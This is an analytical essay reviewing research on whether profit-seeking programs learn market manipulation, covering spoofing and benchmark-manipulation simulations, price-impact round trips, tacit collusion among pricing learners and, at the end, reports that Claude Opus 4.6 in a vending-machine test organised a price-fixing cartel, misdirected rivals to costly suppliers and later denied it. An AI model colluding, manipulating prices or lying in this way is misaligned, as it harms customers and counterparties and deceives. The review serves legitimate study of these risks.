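These results concern incentives, and they depend on a grid that the researchers say they chose partly because manipulation could be optimal there. The researchers calculated the best actions from the grid's known rules, so no program had to discover anything. The study can show when a trader who already knows how to spoof would choose to do it, but it provides no evidence that a trader without a "spoof" button would put the steps together.

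In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a program learned by trial and error, but only how to price its real order. Each time the program came to the market, the simulation posted a misleading bid for 200 units on its behalf, just below the best bid, and the program chose the price of a one-unit sell order. Gu and colleagues contrast this "predefined manipulative action space" with the approach of Cartea and colleagues.

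| Study | Where the misleading order comes from | What the program decides | How the researchers got the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Miranda and colleagues | A ready-made action | Whether and when to use it | Calculation from known rules |
| Gu and colleagues | Posted automatically | The price of the real sell order | Trial and error |
| Cartea and colleagues | Put together from large and ordinary orders | The whole sequence | A theorem, calculation and some simulated learning |
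| Byrd | Put together from waiting bids and cancellations | The whole sequence | Trial and error |

Only the last two are relevant to whether a program that nobody told to spoof will do so. Even there, the designers supplied convenient parts, and a program that had to choose every price and quantity itself would have to search a much larger space.

### Who can be spoofed

Spoofing works only if other traders respond to the orders they see. Wang and colleagues simulated markets with two kinds of ordinary traders. Zero-intelligence traders set prices from their own estimates of the asset's value and ignored past orders. Heuristic belief learners studied recent orders to work out which prices other traders would accept, so a spoofer could mislead only these traders.

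Spoofing misleads a belief learner by distorting the counts it uses to estimate whether a low bid would succeed. The learner compares evidence that sellers accept such prices with the number of bids at that price or higher that nobody accepted. With 5 observations in favor and 5 against, it estimates a 50% chance. If a spoofer then posts a bid for 200 units slightly above that price and keeps it there without a trade, the count becomes 5 in favor and 205 against, and the estimate drops to about 2%. The learner then bids more, which helps raise the price.

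Traders could protect themselves by ignoring the order book, but they would lose useful information. Wang and colleagues looked for stable mixtures of strategies, in which no trader would gain by switching to another available strategy. Without a spoofer, reading the book was worthwhile in a range of markets, and it made prices more accurate and increased the total gains from trade. When the researchers added a spoofer and let the traders adjust, fewer traders read the book, but some still did, so the spoofer could still mislead them, and the total gains from trade fell. The hand-coded spoofer in these simulations could move its bids instantly, so nobody ever filled them, which makes spoofing look safer than it would be for a slower trader.

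Gu and colleagues varied the spoofer's speed and the market's liquidity, which is how easily people can trade large amounts without moving the price. They put 12 traders of each kind in a market with one market maker and one spoofer, and made the market more liquid by having the market maker post its orders closer together and nearer to the asset's value. Spoofing was much less profitable in the liquid markets. The belief learners could see from the market maker's low-priced sell orders that low bids could succeed, and those orders also competed with the spoofer's own sell order.

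The best way to spoof also depended on the market's liquidity. Gu and colleagues searched for the best fixed selling price in each market. In the most liquid market, it was 10 ticks (the smallest price steps) above the asset's estimated value, and the spoofer made many small gains. In the least liquid, it was 140 ticks above, and the spoofer made fewer but larger gains. A spoofer that returned to the market about every 50 time steps earned 13% to 35% more than one that returned about every 167, partly because other traders filled more of the slower spoofer's misleading bids.

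Gu and colleagues optimized the selling prices of two spoofers, one by search and one by reinforcement learning, and these two caused most of the belief learners' losses. A simpler spoofer always offered to sell at one tick above the estimated value. In the more liquid markets, belief learners gained from it because they made more from the cheap stock it sold them than they lost by overbidding. The zero-intelligence traders gained in every market, as they did in Byrd's, by selling to the misled traders at higher prices.

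## Moving a price without misleading anyone

A spoofer can't fool zero-intelligence traders, because they draw no conclusions from other traders' orders. But a program can still profit from moving the price in a market full of them if something outside the market depends on that price.

### Trading at a loss to move a benchmark

A financial benchmark is a published number, such as an average price or an interest rate, that contracts refer to. The best-known example is LIBOR, an estimate of the rate at which banks could borrow from each other. It underlay more than $300 trillion of loans. Banks reported the figures used to calculate LIBOR, so a dishonest bank could manipulate it just by reporting a false figure. A manipulator has to make trades to move a benchmark that is calculated from actual trades.

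Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman (2019), in *An Agent-Based Model of Financial Benchmark Manipulation*, simulated a market of this kind. Ten ordinary traders and one manipulator trade a single asset, one unit at a time, for 10,000 time steps. The benchmark is the average price of all the trades. The manipulator also holds outside contracts, and its score is

gains from trading + 40 × benchmark

or minus 40 times the benchmark, if it holds the opposite contracts and wants the number to fall.

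The ordinary traders are zero-intelligence traders, which set prices from their own estimates of the asset's value. They use the best offer on the other side only to decide whether to accept it, so no order changes their estimates. The manipulator follows the same rule but shifts its prices in the direction that helps its contracts.

Suppose the manipulator wants a high benchmark, and the other traders have made 20 trades at a price of 1,000. The manipulator then buys five units at 1,100 each, though each is worth 1,000 to it. It overpays by 500, but the average price rises to 1,020 and its contracts gain 40 × 20 = 800, leaving it 300 better off. The sellers gain 500, and whoever is on the other side of the contracts loses 800. If the other traders had made 100 trades instead of 20, the same purchases would have raised the average by less than 5, and the manipulator would have lost money.

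The simulations had the same winners and losers. Shearer and colleagues looked for stable combinations of strategies, as Wang and colleagues did with spoofing. The manipulator could shift its prices by 0, 500, 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000, in a market where the asset's value averaged 100,000. It chose 2,500 in every setting. It did worse in the market than an honest trader would have, but more than made up for this on its contracts. The ordinary traders gained as a group, so they had no reason to avoid the manipulator. Total gains from trade in the market fell because the manipulator's prices encouraged people to make trades that would otherwise not have been worthwhile.

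Here the researchers wrote the manipulator's strategy by hand. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) added strategies learned through deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network in place of a table of estimates. They report the same pattern of losses in the market and larger gains on the benchmark. In his *Written Testimony before the US Senate Committee on Banking*, Wellman (2023) said his group's research showed that an AI could learn to manipulate a benchmark "given only the objective of seeking profit".

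That is accurate, but the profit includes the outside contracts. The designers gave the trader a reason to move the benchmark, and it only had to find a way. Finding one is probably easier than learning to spoof, since every purchase at a high price raises the average directly and the trader doesn't have to wait for anyone to react.

The case is still a problem for anyone who relies on restricting an AI system to one subject. All the program does is trade one asset, yet the people it harms hold contracts elsewhere and may never have traded that asset. A detector like Byrd's, which looks for a spoofer's sequence of placed and cancelled orders, might also miss it, because this program's orders are meant to be filled.

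### Why a round trip can make money

The simulated market of Tsaknaki and colleagues has no other traders at all. When the program buys v units, the market price rises permanently by

θ × v^δ

and it falls by the same amount when the program sells v units. Each trade also has a temporary cost. The program pays κv per unit above the market price when it buys and receives κv per unit below it when it sells. In the experiments θ is 0.0001, κ is 0.0003 and δ is 0.1.

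An exponent below 1 makes the price impact concave, meaning that doubling a trade less than doubles the price move. With δ at 0.1, doubling a trade increases the move by only 7%. To see why this matters, consider a trader that buys twice and then sells everything:

1. It buys a units at the starting price. The price rises by θa^δ.
2. It buys another a units at the higher price. The price rises by θa^δ again.
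3. It sells all 2a units at 2θa^δ above the starting price.

Relative to the starting price, the sale brings in an extra 4θa^(1+δ) and the second purchase costs an extra θa^(1+δ). The temporary costs are κa² for each purchase and 4κa² for the sale. The expected profit is therefore

3θa^(1+δ) − 6κa²

If the trader makes the size *a* ten times smaller, the costs become 100 times smaller, but the gain from the price moves becomes only about 13 times smaller. A small enough round trip is therefore always profitable when δ is below 1. With the values in the experiments, *a* has to be below about 0.14 units for the round trip to be profitable, and the best size is about 0.07.

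When δ is exactly 1, both terms shrink at the same rate, so trading in smaller amounts doesn't help. The expected profit of any round trip is then (θ/2 − κ) times the sum of the squared trades, which is negative for these values of θ and κ.

The fixed-response test shows that any expected profit comes from moving the price. If the program's trades didn't move the price, every round trip would lose its temporary costs on average, and the best policy would be not to trade.

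### What the learner found

Tsaknaki and colleagues trained a neural network that could buy or sell any quantity but had to end with no holdings. Its inputs were its holdings, the current step and the price, but not the price formula. After 500 practice rounds of 21 steps, it bought during the first 20 steps and sold everything in the last.

The formula gives a best expected profit of about 0.0005 for a plan of this shape with equal purchases, and the learner earned roughly that much. Spreading the sale over the last three steps would have about doubled the profit.

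The researchers compared it with a trader that knew the form of the price formula but had to estimate θ, κ and δ from a sample of simulated orders. This model-based trader then calculated what should have been its best plan. Another trader knew the exact values. The table shows their average earnings, in units of 0.0001:

| Volatility | Learner, 500 practice rounds | Model-based trader, 500 orders | Model-based trader, 5,000 orders | Trader with exact values |
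|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.002) | 5 | −1,071 | 13 | 23 |
| Medium (0.003) | 5 | −2,562 | 1 | 25 |
| High (0.0168) | 11 | −5,942 | −4,082 | 48 |

Volatility is the size of the random price movements at each step. When volatility was low, the model-based trader beat the learner, but only with ten times as much data. With 500 orders, the model-based trader lost money at every volatility level, probably because bad estimates led it to make trades that were too large.

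At medium volatility, the learner did better than the model-based trader, even when that trader had 5,000 orders. Tsaknaki and colleagues count both profits as statistically significant. But when they repeated the model-based procedure 100 times, its earnings differed significantly from zero in only 5% of the repetitions, about what chance would produce. The trader with exact values earned five times as much as the learner on average, but its results varied more than six times as much, and its profit, unlike the learner's, was not significant.

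At high volatility, neither the learner nor the trader with exact values made a profit distinguishable from luck over 1,000 test runs. The researchers derived that volatility level from real data on Microsoft's share price, but the learner demonstrably made money only at levels about a sixth and an eighth as high.

The learner's reward raises another doubt. As printed in the paper, the reward at each step is the price times the quantity bought, minus the temporary cost, so a purchase counts as income when it actually costs money. Tsaknaki and colleagues themselves link the learner's preference for buying to this formula. When they reversed the sign of the first term, the learner mostly sold during the first 20 steps.

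Selling first and buying back is just as profitable in this market. But the learner may have bought first because the formula rewarded buying, not because it had found that buying raised the price at which it would later sell. The formula doesn't obviously explain why the learner's trades became smaller during training, and their size makes the round trip profitable. The experiment is better evidence that a learner can end up with a manipulative policy than that pursuing profit led it there.

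### How much depends on the formula

The round trip relies on the price impact being concave and permanent. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite many studies that find concave impact, but those studies concern the immediate effect of individual trades. If that effect fades, the early purchases do less to raise the final selling price. The researchers leave fading impact and markets with several strategic traders to future work.

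The timing in the model also helps the trader. Each trade takes place at the price before its own permanent impact, so the final sale lowers the price only after the trader has been paid. If each trade took place at the price after its full permanent impact, the three-step trade would lose money at any size. Four small purchases followed by one sale would still be profitable at δ = 0.1, so concavity can make manipulation profitable without this advantage, but the trader needs more steps.

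None of this is a criticism of the mathematics. Tsaknaki and colleagues show that if a market allows profitable round trips, a learner can find one without knowing the formula. They say they are not claiming that reinforcement learning creates manipulation where none exists.

### Mechanisms and believers

In these two experiments, the program's trades change a price or payment through a rule that applies regardless of what anyone believes. A spoofer instead places orders that distort a person's or another program's estimate of supply, demand or value.

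One way to tell spoofing from benchmark manipulation is to imagine that every trader knows what the program is doing. Traders who know that a bid is fake can ignore it, so the spoofer loses its advantage. The benchmark manipulator could announce its plans, and each expensive purchase would still raise the average. Sellers might demand higher prices from it, but that would also raise the average. The market of Tsaknaki and colleagues has nobody who could be told what the program is doing.

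The simulations partly support this. When Wang and colleagues let traders adjust to a spoofer, some stopped reading the order book. Shearer and colleagues also let the ordinary traders adjust, and manipulating the benchmark remained worthwhile, but these traders could change only how readily they accepted the best offer.

Trend followers, who buy because the price has been rising, fall somewhere in between. Mizuta (2020), in *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?*, used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies and alters the best-scoring strategies. Mizuta had not intended the algorithm to manipulate the market, but in a simulated market containing trend followers it found a "pump-and-dump", in which the program buys to start a rise, lets the trend followers push the price further, and sells to them.

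A trend follower's rule is in effect a forecast that a price rise will continue, and the program's purchases make that forecast wrong. In this sense the program misleads the trend follower. But the rule is as fixed as a price formula, and the program can exploit it without representing it as a forecast.

Mizuta also points out that searching for a strategy on recorded prices (backtesting) would not discover this manipulation, because the program's trades cannot move past prices. Backtesting is therefore a version of the fixed-response test, and a firm that trains its program only on old data is less likely to end up with a manipulator than one that trains it in a responsive simulation or a live market.

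These cases strengthen the argument from profit to means in one respect. The argument's second premise is that profit depends on how other participants respond, but the benchmark manipulator needs very little from them beyond their willingness to sell. A contract's payment formula alone can lead a program with a narrow objective to affect people whom that objective doesn't appear to involve. The cases don't show that any program learned what a trader believed or how to change it.

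Someone might reply that real prices don't follow formulas. On a real exchange, a purchase raises the price because sellers withdraw their offers, ask for more, or suspect that the buyer knows something they don't. The formula only summarizes these reactions, so a program that exploits the formula is exploiting people.

This is partly right. Some of the impact is mechanical, since a buyer who takes the cheapest offers leaves the more expensive ones. But for the price to stay higher, other people usually have to keep asking or bidding more. If a learner's round trip made money on a real exchange, much of the profit would probably come from changing what people believed about the asset. The learner would then be influencing the price through other people's responses, even if it observed only its holdings, the time and the price.

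The reply doesn't show that the learner would succeed there, though. A human dealer who has seen the pattern a few times might expect the large sale at the end and stop raising the price after each purchase, leaving the learner to pay the costs of its trades.

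## Pricing agents and prices above the competitive level

Most of the traders and price formulas in the experiments so far don't change how they respond as a program trades against them. In pricing experiments, the rival is usually another program that is also learning. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of Q-learning sellers compete in a simulated market, and the sellers settled on prices well above the competitive level. The researchers concluded that each seller had learned to punish the other for undercutting. Later work reproduces the high prices but casts doubt on whether the sellers learn to punish undercutting.

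### A forced price cut

The two sellers' products differ slightly, and each unit costs 1 to make. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from the first seller is

e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Economists call this logit demand. The 1 at the end accounts for people who buy from neither seller. The competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price is about 1.93.

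Each seller chooses from 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97, and its state is the pair of prices from the last round. That gives 225 states and a table of 3,375 entries. The reward is the seller's own profit, and the discount factor is 0.95. The sellers pick prices at random at first, then less and less often. With mid-range settings, a pair took about 850,000 rounds on average to settle.

Calvano and colleagues measure the result by profit gain, which is like the collusion index but uses profits, with 0 as the competitive profit and 1 as the monopoly profit. Profit gain averaged 0.85 in the version they studied most closely and stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning settings. Profits change little near the monopoly price, so two sellers that both charge 1.78 score 0.68 on the collusion index but 0.87 on profit gain.

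When both sellers charge 1.78, each earns about 0.323 a round. If its rival stayed at 1.78, a seller could earn about 0.355 by cutting its price to 1.60. A seller that keeps charging 1.78 has therefore either learned that its rival would respond to a cut by lowering its own price, or failed to learn that it could earn more by cutting its price.

After the two sellers had finished learning, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to undercut the other for a single round, then let both follow their learned rules again. When the starting price was 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. Undercutting reduced the seller's discounted profits by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

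If the sellers had learned to deter each other in this way, they would be influencing each other in the sense used here. Each would keep its price high because a cut would lower the other's later prices. Neither would need to mislead the other, and nobody would have written a punishment rule for them. With profit as their only goal, they would have learned a policy that makes money through the rival's responses, as premise 3 of the argument from profit to means requires.

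### Evidence for the punishment reading

Calvano and colleagues ran two other tests besides the forced price cut. When they removed the sellers' memory, so that neither could react to the other's last price, the profit gain was only slightly higher than the coarse price grid alone would produce. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the profit gain to 0.16. We would expect both results if high prices depend on the threat of a later response.

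But both changes also affect how well the sellers learn. A seller without memory has 15 entries to fill in instead of 3,375, so each entry gets about 225 times as many updates. Better estimates alone might lead to competitive prices. The discount factor affects how quickly new information replaces old. Calvano and colleagues use this to explain why the profit gain rose slightly again at discount factors below 0.35, where a threat should matter even less.

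The results with extra exploration better support the explanation that punishment keeps prices high. With three sellers, the profit gain was 0.64. When the researchers had the sellers explore more and learn more gradually, it rose to about 0.75, and the sellers' rules were more often best responses to one another. If high prices came only from too little exploration, more exploration should have lowered them.

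A review that Calvano and colleagues cite found that people in laboratory markets often colluded tacitly when there were two sellers, rarely when there were three, and almost never when there were four or more, although some newer experiments find more collusion in larger groups. The programs still had a profit gain of 0.56 with four sellers. They might be better than people at coordinating, but the comparison is harder to interpret because each program had a table of more than 750,000 entries to fill in and so had explored much less of its market.

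In another variant, one seller entered and left the market at random. The average profit gain fell below 0.60, and the response to undercutting became so mild that undercutting was profitable in a sizable fraction of cases. Prices still stayed well above the competitive level, so even in these experiments, high prices did not always depend on effective punishment.

### Testing the punishment

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated this experiment by training 1,024 pairs of agents. The average collusion index was 0.668, and rivals responded to a forced price cut as they had in the earlier experiment. With learning turned off, they checked whether the learned rules worked like a punishment scheme, a rule that keeps prices at an agreed level by making it unprofitable to leave that level.

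One test forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level. This helps the rival, which gains customers and could keep its own price unchanged. But in 960 pairs the rival cut its price, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then returned to their old level as they did after an undercut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso credit Epivent and Lambin with finding this earlier. The sellers clearly had not learned a rule specifically against undercutting, but the result does not rule out punishment, since a rule that reacts to every departure from the usual price can still deter undercutting.

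Another test matched the sellers with a rival programmed to punish any undercutting forever, and 77% of them soon undercut it. Against nine scripted rivals, the collusion index averaged only 0.155, ranging from 0.12 against a rival that always charged the competitive price to 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. The sellers therefore had no general ability to recognize a rival that would punish them. But they had not met these scripted rivals during training, so they could still have learned how their own partner reacts.

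The researchers also examined why prices return after a disturbance. Once learning stops, each pair of prices completely determines the next. Because only 225 pairs are possible, prices must eventually settle on one pair or repeat a cycle of pairs. Either outcome is called an attractor. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of sellers (89%), there was only one attractor, so prices had to return to it after any disturbance.

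For comparison, the researchers filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers. Prices set by these tables returned after a disturbance 70% of the time, in about 14 rounds, while the trained sellers' prices returned 99% of the time, in about 5 rounds. Because prices often returned without any training, a return alone is weak evidence that the sellers learned to punish.

Calvano and colleagues had found much the same pattern. In 92% of their sessions, prices reached the usual level from every starting point, which they took as a sign that the sellers had learned to resume cooperating after a price war. A forgiving punishment scheme would also return prices to one level from any starting point, so the finding fits both readings.

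Calvano and colleagues also anticipated the objection that prices might return mechanically. They note that after a small forced cut, both sellers cut their prices further before raising them again, and argue that this makes sense as punishment but would be odd in a system that was merely drifting back to its earlier prices. That inference seems too quick to me for lookup tables, since a table can return prices to their earlier level by any route, including one that first takes them lower.

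The sellers' tables were large enough to hold a punishment scheme. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote two by hand in tables of the same size, one that eventually stopped punishing the rival and one that never did, and both worked as intended. The learned tables did not resemble either. A seller's responses to different rival prices correlated only weakly with the most profitable one-round responses (average rank correlation 0.18).

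### New partners and better plans

The largest change came when the researchers matched sellers from separate training runs, again with learning off. The average collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Calvano and colleagues had matched sellers the same way but let them keep learning. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that the profit gain in that experiment fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

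This means that a seller did not carry a collusive strategy from one market to the next. The original partners may still have influenced each other, because a response that works on only one partner can deter that partner. But the result with new partners is the relevant one for a firm that trains its pricing program in simulation and then deploys it against competitors it did not train with.

As mentioned earlier, sellers could gain 17.5% on average by switching to the best plan against their partner's actual rule, and this result bears most directly on deterrence. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already using a best plan, and in only one pair were both sellers doing so. The sellers' responses usually made a single undercut unprofitable, but abandoning the old policy altogether could still be profitable.

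Calvano and colleagues had found, by contrast, that in about half of their sessions each seller's rule was a best response to the other's at the prices they charged, and that the average loss from not playing a best response was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the two results are compatible, because they read the 0.2% as the gain from changing one choice and then going back to the old rule. A seller that keeps departing from the old rule can reach states where that rule is worse and improve on it again in every round. At a discount factor of 0.95, improvements worth 1% of total discounted profit in each round would add up to about 20%.

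By their own account, the high prices survived because the sellers stopped exploring too soon to find the plans that would have beaten them. As random choices became rare, each pair of sellers visited only a few states, and the entries for all the others stayed close to their early values.

Less exploration does not always lead to higher prices. Dividing the same price range into 200 steps without training the sellers for longer reduced the average collusion index from 0.64 to 0.23. The sellers apparently need a certain amount of experience to coordinate, but that amount is too little for them to learn how to exploit each other.

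These results all come from Q-learning with a table, one demand curve and one discount factor. The sellers trained for a fixed two million rounds, with a fresh start every 10,000 rounds, instead of until their rules stopped changing. Five further pairs trained by the original stopping rule gave similar results, though the gain from the best plan was smaller, at 10.4%. The argument about attractors requires a finite number of states, so it does not apply to sellers that use neural networks.

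In a more direct test of influence, one seller would continue to learn and explore while its partner's price stayed fixed at the usual level. If the seller soon began to undercut, but did not when the partner could react, the partner's reaction was keeping the seller's price high. If the seller kept its price high in both cases, the cause would be poor learning.

### High prices without punishment

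Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, show how two learners can keep prices high when neither remembers the other's prices. They attribute this to the learners making the same estimation errors at the same time.

Take the earlier market in which a seller's sales are 12, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price, and allow only the prices 6 and 4. If both sellers charge 6, each earns 36, and if both charge 4, each earns 32. If they charge different prices, the cheaper seller earns 40 and the other 24. Charging 4 is therefore better whatever the rival does. Suppose each seller keeps one estimate for each price, cares only about the current round, and rarely experiments:

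1. Both charge 6, so both estimate that a price of 6 earns about 36.
2. One seller experiments with 4 a few times and earns 40. Its estimate for 4 rises above 36, and it switches.
3. The other seller now earns 24 at a price of 6, so it soon switches too.
4. Both earn 32, and their estimates for 4 fall toward 32.
5. They seldom try 6 any more, so their estimates for it remain too high, left over from when both were charging it. Once the estimate for 4 falls below the estimate for 6, they go back to 6.

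In step 5, a seller that charged 6 alone would earn only 24. Each seller goes back to 6 because its estimate of what 6 earns is out of date, and because both go back at about the same time, the estimate looks right. Banchio and Mantegazza call this "spontaneous coupling". It disappears if the sellers update their estimates for every price equally fast, including the prices they seldom charge.

Each seller's price affects the other's estimates, and so the other's later prices. But a seller that optimizes only for the current round does not take this effect into account when it sets its price.

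Asker, Fershtman and Pakes reached a similar conclusion from simulations. Prices ended up high when the simulated sellers learned only from the prices they had charged, but fell to the competitive level when the sellers also estimated what every other price would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the coupling they describe can sustain those high prices without any punishment.

In their reply, *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues attribute the disagreement to exploration. They say that Asker and colleagues' sellers explore mechanically, while their own sellers explore at random and learn "genuinely collusive strategies". The distinction is fair, so a result from one kind of learner does not automatically explain the other. But the 17.5% gain comes from sellers that did explore at random.

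### Sellers that leave out their rivals

Many firms use a simpler method than reinforcement learning: they estimate a demand curve from their past prices and sales, then charge the price it predicts will be most profitable. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies sellers that do this without including their rivals' prices in their estimates.

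In the same market, a seller's sales are 12 − 2p + r, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. If the two prices have always been equal in the seller's records, its sales have followed 12 − p. The seller therefore estimates that raising its price by 1 loses one sale, when it would lose two, and charges 6, the monopoly price. If r had varied independently around 4, the seller would have estimated 16 − 2p and charged 4, the competitive price.

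Baek and colleagues prove that prices can start moving together even if the sellers begin by trying unrelated random prices. If the sellers' average starting prices are similar and on the same side of the competitive price, both sellers then revise their prices in the same direction. This correlation makes customers look less sensitive to price than they are, so prices end up too high. In the limiting case where two sellers start at the same average price with very little random variation, they reach the monopoly price if that average is below the competitive price.

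The researchers also ran simulations based on demand estimates for apartments in Greater Boston and found high prices under a broad range of starting conditions. They treated actual rents as the competitive level, so the results show what this kind of software could do in such a market and are not evidence that Boston landlords were overcharging.

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) finds that where prices settle depends on whether the sellers keep experimenting. If each seller keeps adding independent random changes to its price, the changes reveal how customers really respond, and prices become competitive. If the sellers gradually stop experimenting, prices can settle at many different levels. Three runs with the same settings produced one outcome near the competitive price, one near the monopoly price and one clearly different from both.

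Their sellers also have a reason to take rivals' prices into account. A seller that does so earns more than one that doesn't, and its presence brings the market to the competitive price. Firms that noticed the higher earnings would switch, but a firm that saw only its own healthy profits might have no reason to look for them.

Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration*, simulated Q-learning sellers with every pairing of 1,000 combinations of learning rate, exploration rate and discount factor, and counted the profits made during learning. When each seller's designer chose the best settings against the other's, prices were only slightly above the competitive level. Very high prices required settings that the designers would have had to choose jointly.

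Although nobody wrote a collusive rule in any of these experiments, people chose how each seller would learn and explore, and those choices affected how high prices went. This qualifies the premise that nobody specified the route to high profits.

### Learners that use neural networks

Stronger learning methods might find the punishments that a table-based seller misses. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) uses soft actor-critic, in which one neural network estimates the value of each price and another chooses the price. The sellers can charge any price in a range, and what they learn about one price changes their estimates for similar prices. They maximize average profit, so the method needs no discount factor.

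Frick ran 100 simulations in the same logit market. After 50,000 rounds, far fewer than Q-learning usually needs, the average profit gain was about 0.30, and individual runs ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. Frick then forced each seller to undercut for one round, and the cut was unprofitable in 36% of the tests. In those tests, the rival responded by cutting its own price, then gradually raised it again. Frick describes the high prices in these cases as mutual best responses.

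In the run that Frick examined in detail, prices returned to the high level after a small change, but after a large one they fell to about the competitive level and stayed there. Most of the table-based pairs could not have responded in both ways, because each of those pairs ended at the same prices wherever it started.

The 36% figure is still hard to interpret. After 10,000 rounds, when prices were close to competitive, 41% of the forced cuts were already unprofitable. A seller charging close to the competitive price has little to gain from cutting, whether or not its rival reacts. Even at a profit gain of 0.30, a seller charging the same price as its rival can raise its profit by only about 1% for one round with the best cut, assuming the rival doesn't react.

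Frick also tested price cuts that lasted five rounds, and 83% of the cuts that were unprofitable over one round remained unprofitable. This is stronger evidence than a single undercut provides, but Frick did not search for the best plan against the rival's rule, which is the test the table-based sellers failed. Frick leaves matching sellers with new partners to future work. These runs are a minority, but they are the best candidates so far for learned deterrence among the more capable learners.

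### German gas stations

Most of the evidence from real markets comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to gas stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Because stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, the researchers used adoption decisions at the brands' headquarters to predict adoption at individual stations.

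Adoption raised margins only at stations that had competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. In a working-paper version, Assad put the increase at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted, with no change where only one did.

The higher margins seem to come from the interaction between competing stations' programs. If the software had just helped stations judge what drivers were willing to pay, stations without competitors should have gained too, but they did not. Margins also did not rise when only one station adopted the software, so one station's program could not raise prices on its own.

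But nearly every explanation in this section involves an interaction between programs. Two sellers might punish each other, share the same estimation errors, or mistake each other's price changes for patient customers, and any of these might raise margins only when both use software. The study's data did not show what the software was doing, or even whether it learned by trial and error, so the programs might have been following rules for matching a competitor's price.

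According to Frick, German stations changed their prices about once an hour, and margins rose over a couple of years. At one round an hour, the 850,000 rounds that table-based sellers needed would take about 97 years, and Frick's 50,000 rounds would take nearly six. If the German programs learned to collude, they probably either learned much faster than these simulated sellers or did much of their learning before the stations installed them.

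### Influence on rivals, or only high prices

A seller may charge a high price because a cut would provoke its rival, or it may do so by mistake. We can distinguish these cases by considering what would happen if the seller learned exactly how its customers and rivals respond. It would still have a reason to keep its price high in the first case, but would cut it in the second.

| Evidence | Are prices high? | Did a seller learn to keep its price high because of its rival's response? |
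|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues; Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | Yes | Partly at most: a one-round cut usually loses money, but better plans exist for nearly every seller |
| Banchio and Mantegazza; Asker and colleagues | Yes | No: better estimates remove the high prices |
| Baek and colleagues; Wu and Zeevi | Sometimes | No: the sellers misjudge their customers |
| Frick | Moderately | Possibly, in a minority of tests |
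| Assad and colleagues | Margins rose | Unknown |

The entry for the table-based sellers is also uncertain because the plan that earns 17.5% more takes the partner's reactions into account, so it might work by steering the partner's prices. If so, the task rewards influence, and the sellers failed to find the best way to exert it. Finding out would require comparing that plan with the best plan against fixed prices.

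In the clearest case of learned influence on a rival's prices, a language model faced a rival programmed to copy the model's last price. That rival responded instantly and always in the same way, but two learners do not respond to each other like that. The pricing experiments therefore give the argument from profit to means less support than their reputation suggests, at least for the premise that learners find ways to profit from others' responses. Customers pay the higher price whether sellers reach it by influencing their rivals or by mistake, and a safeguard that looked only for influence would miss the sellers that reach it by mistake.

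## Language-model agents told to make a profit

A pricing program built on a lookup table learns by trial and error, and it can influence its rival only through its own price. A language model can also write to the rival and suggest that they both charge more. It was trained on a great deal of text about how people bargain, threaten and break promises, so it can make this suggestion from the start, even in an unfamiliar market.

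Premise 3 of the argument from profit to means is about learning by trial and error, but most of the models in this section don't learn that way. Their information about people comes from notes they keep during the game and from their training. The list of permitted actions also limits them less. Byrd's trader had six actions, each with a narrow effect on the order book, whereas the single action of sending an email can convey an order, a promise or a lie.

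Many language models also write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can look for a plan in the text. But the text may omit or misdescribe what led to the action, so researchers have to check it against what the model did.

### One vending machine and an inbox

The best-known experiments come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests how AI models run businesses. Its *Vending-Bench 2* puts one model in charge of a simulated vending machine for a year. The model starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. It finds suppliers online, emails them to negotiate and order, stocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to overcharge it, and unhappy customers write to demand refunds. A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

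The prompt tells the model that its primary goal is to maximize profits and its bank balance. It adds that the company will judge the model "solely on your bank account balance at the end of one year of operation".

Vending-Bench Arena uses the same simulation but puts several models at one location, each with its own machine. They can email and trade with one another, and each gets its own score. In the July 2026 round, according to Inc. Russia, the models knew their rivals were AI systems but saw them only under human pseudonyms. They could complain to management, which never intervened.

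Press accounts often confuse the two tests. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives $11,182 as the average balance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 after a year of competition, but Opus 5 reached that balance working alone. TechFeed reports that it finished with about $7,000 in the Arena.

### Cartels among the machines

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its Arena competitors into a price-fixing cartel, according to Claude World, a fan site that summarizes Andon Labs' findings. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that the price of bottled water rose to $3. The model also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later.

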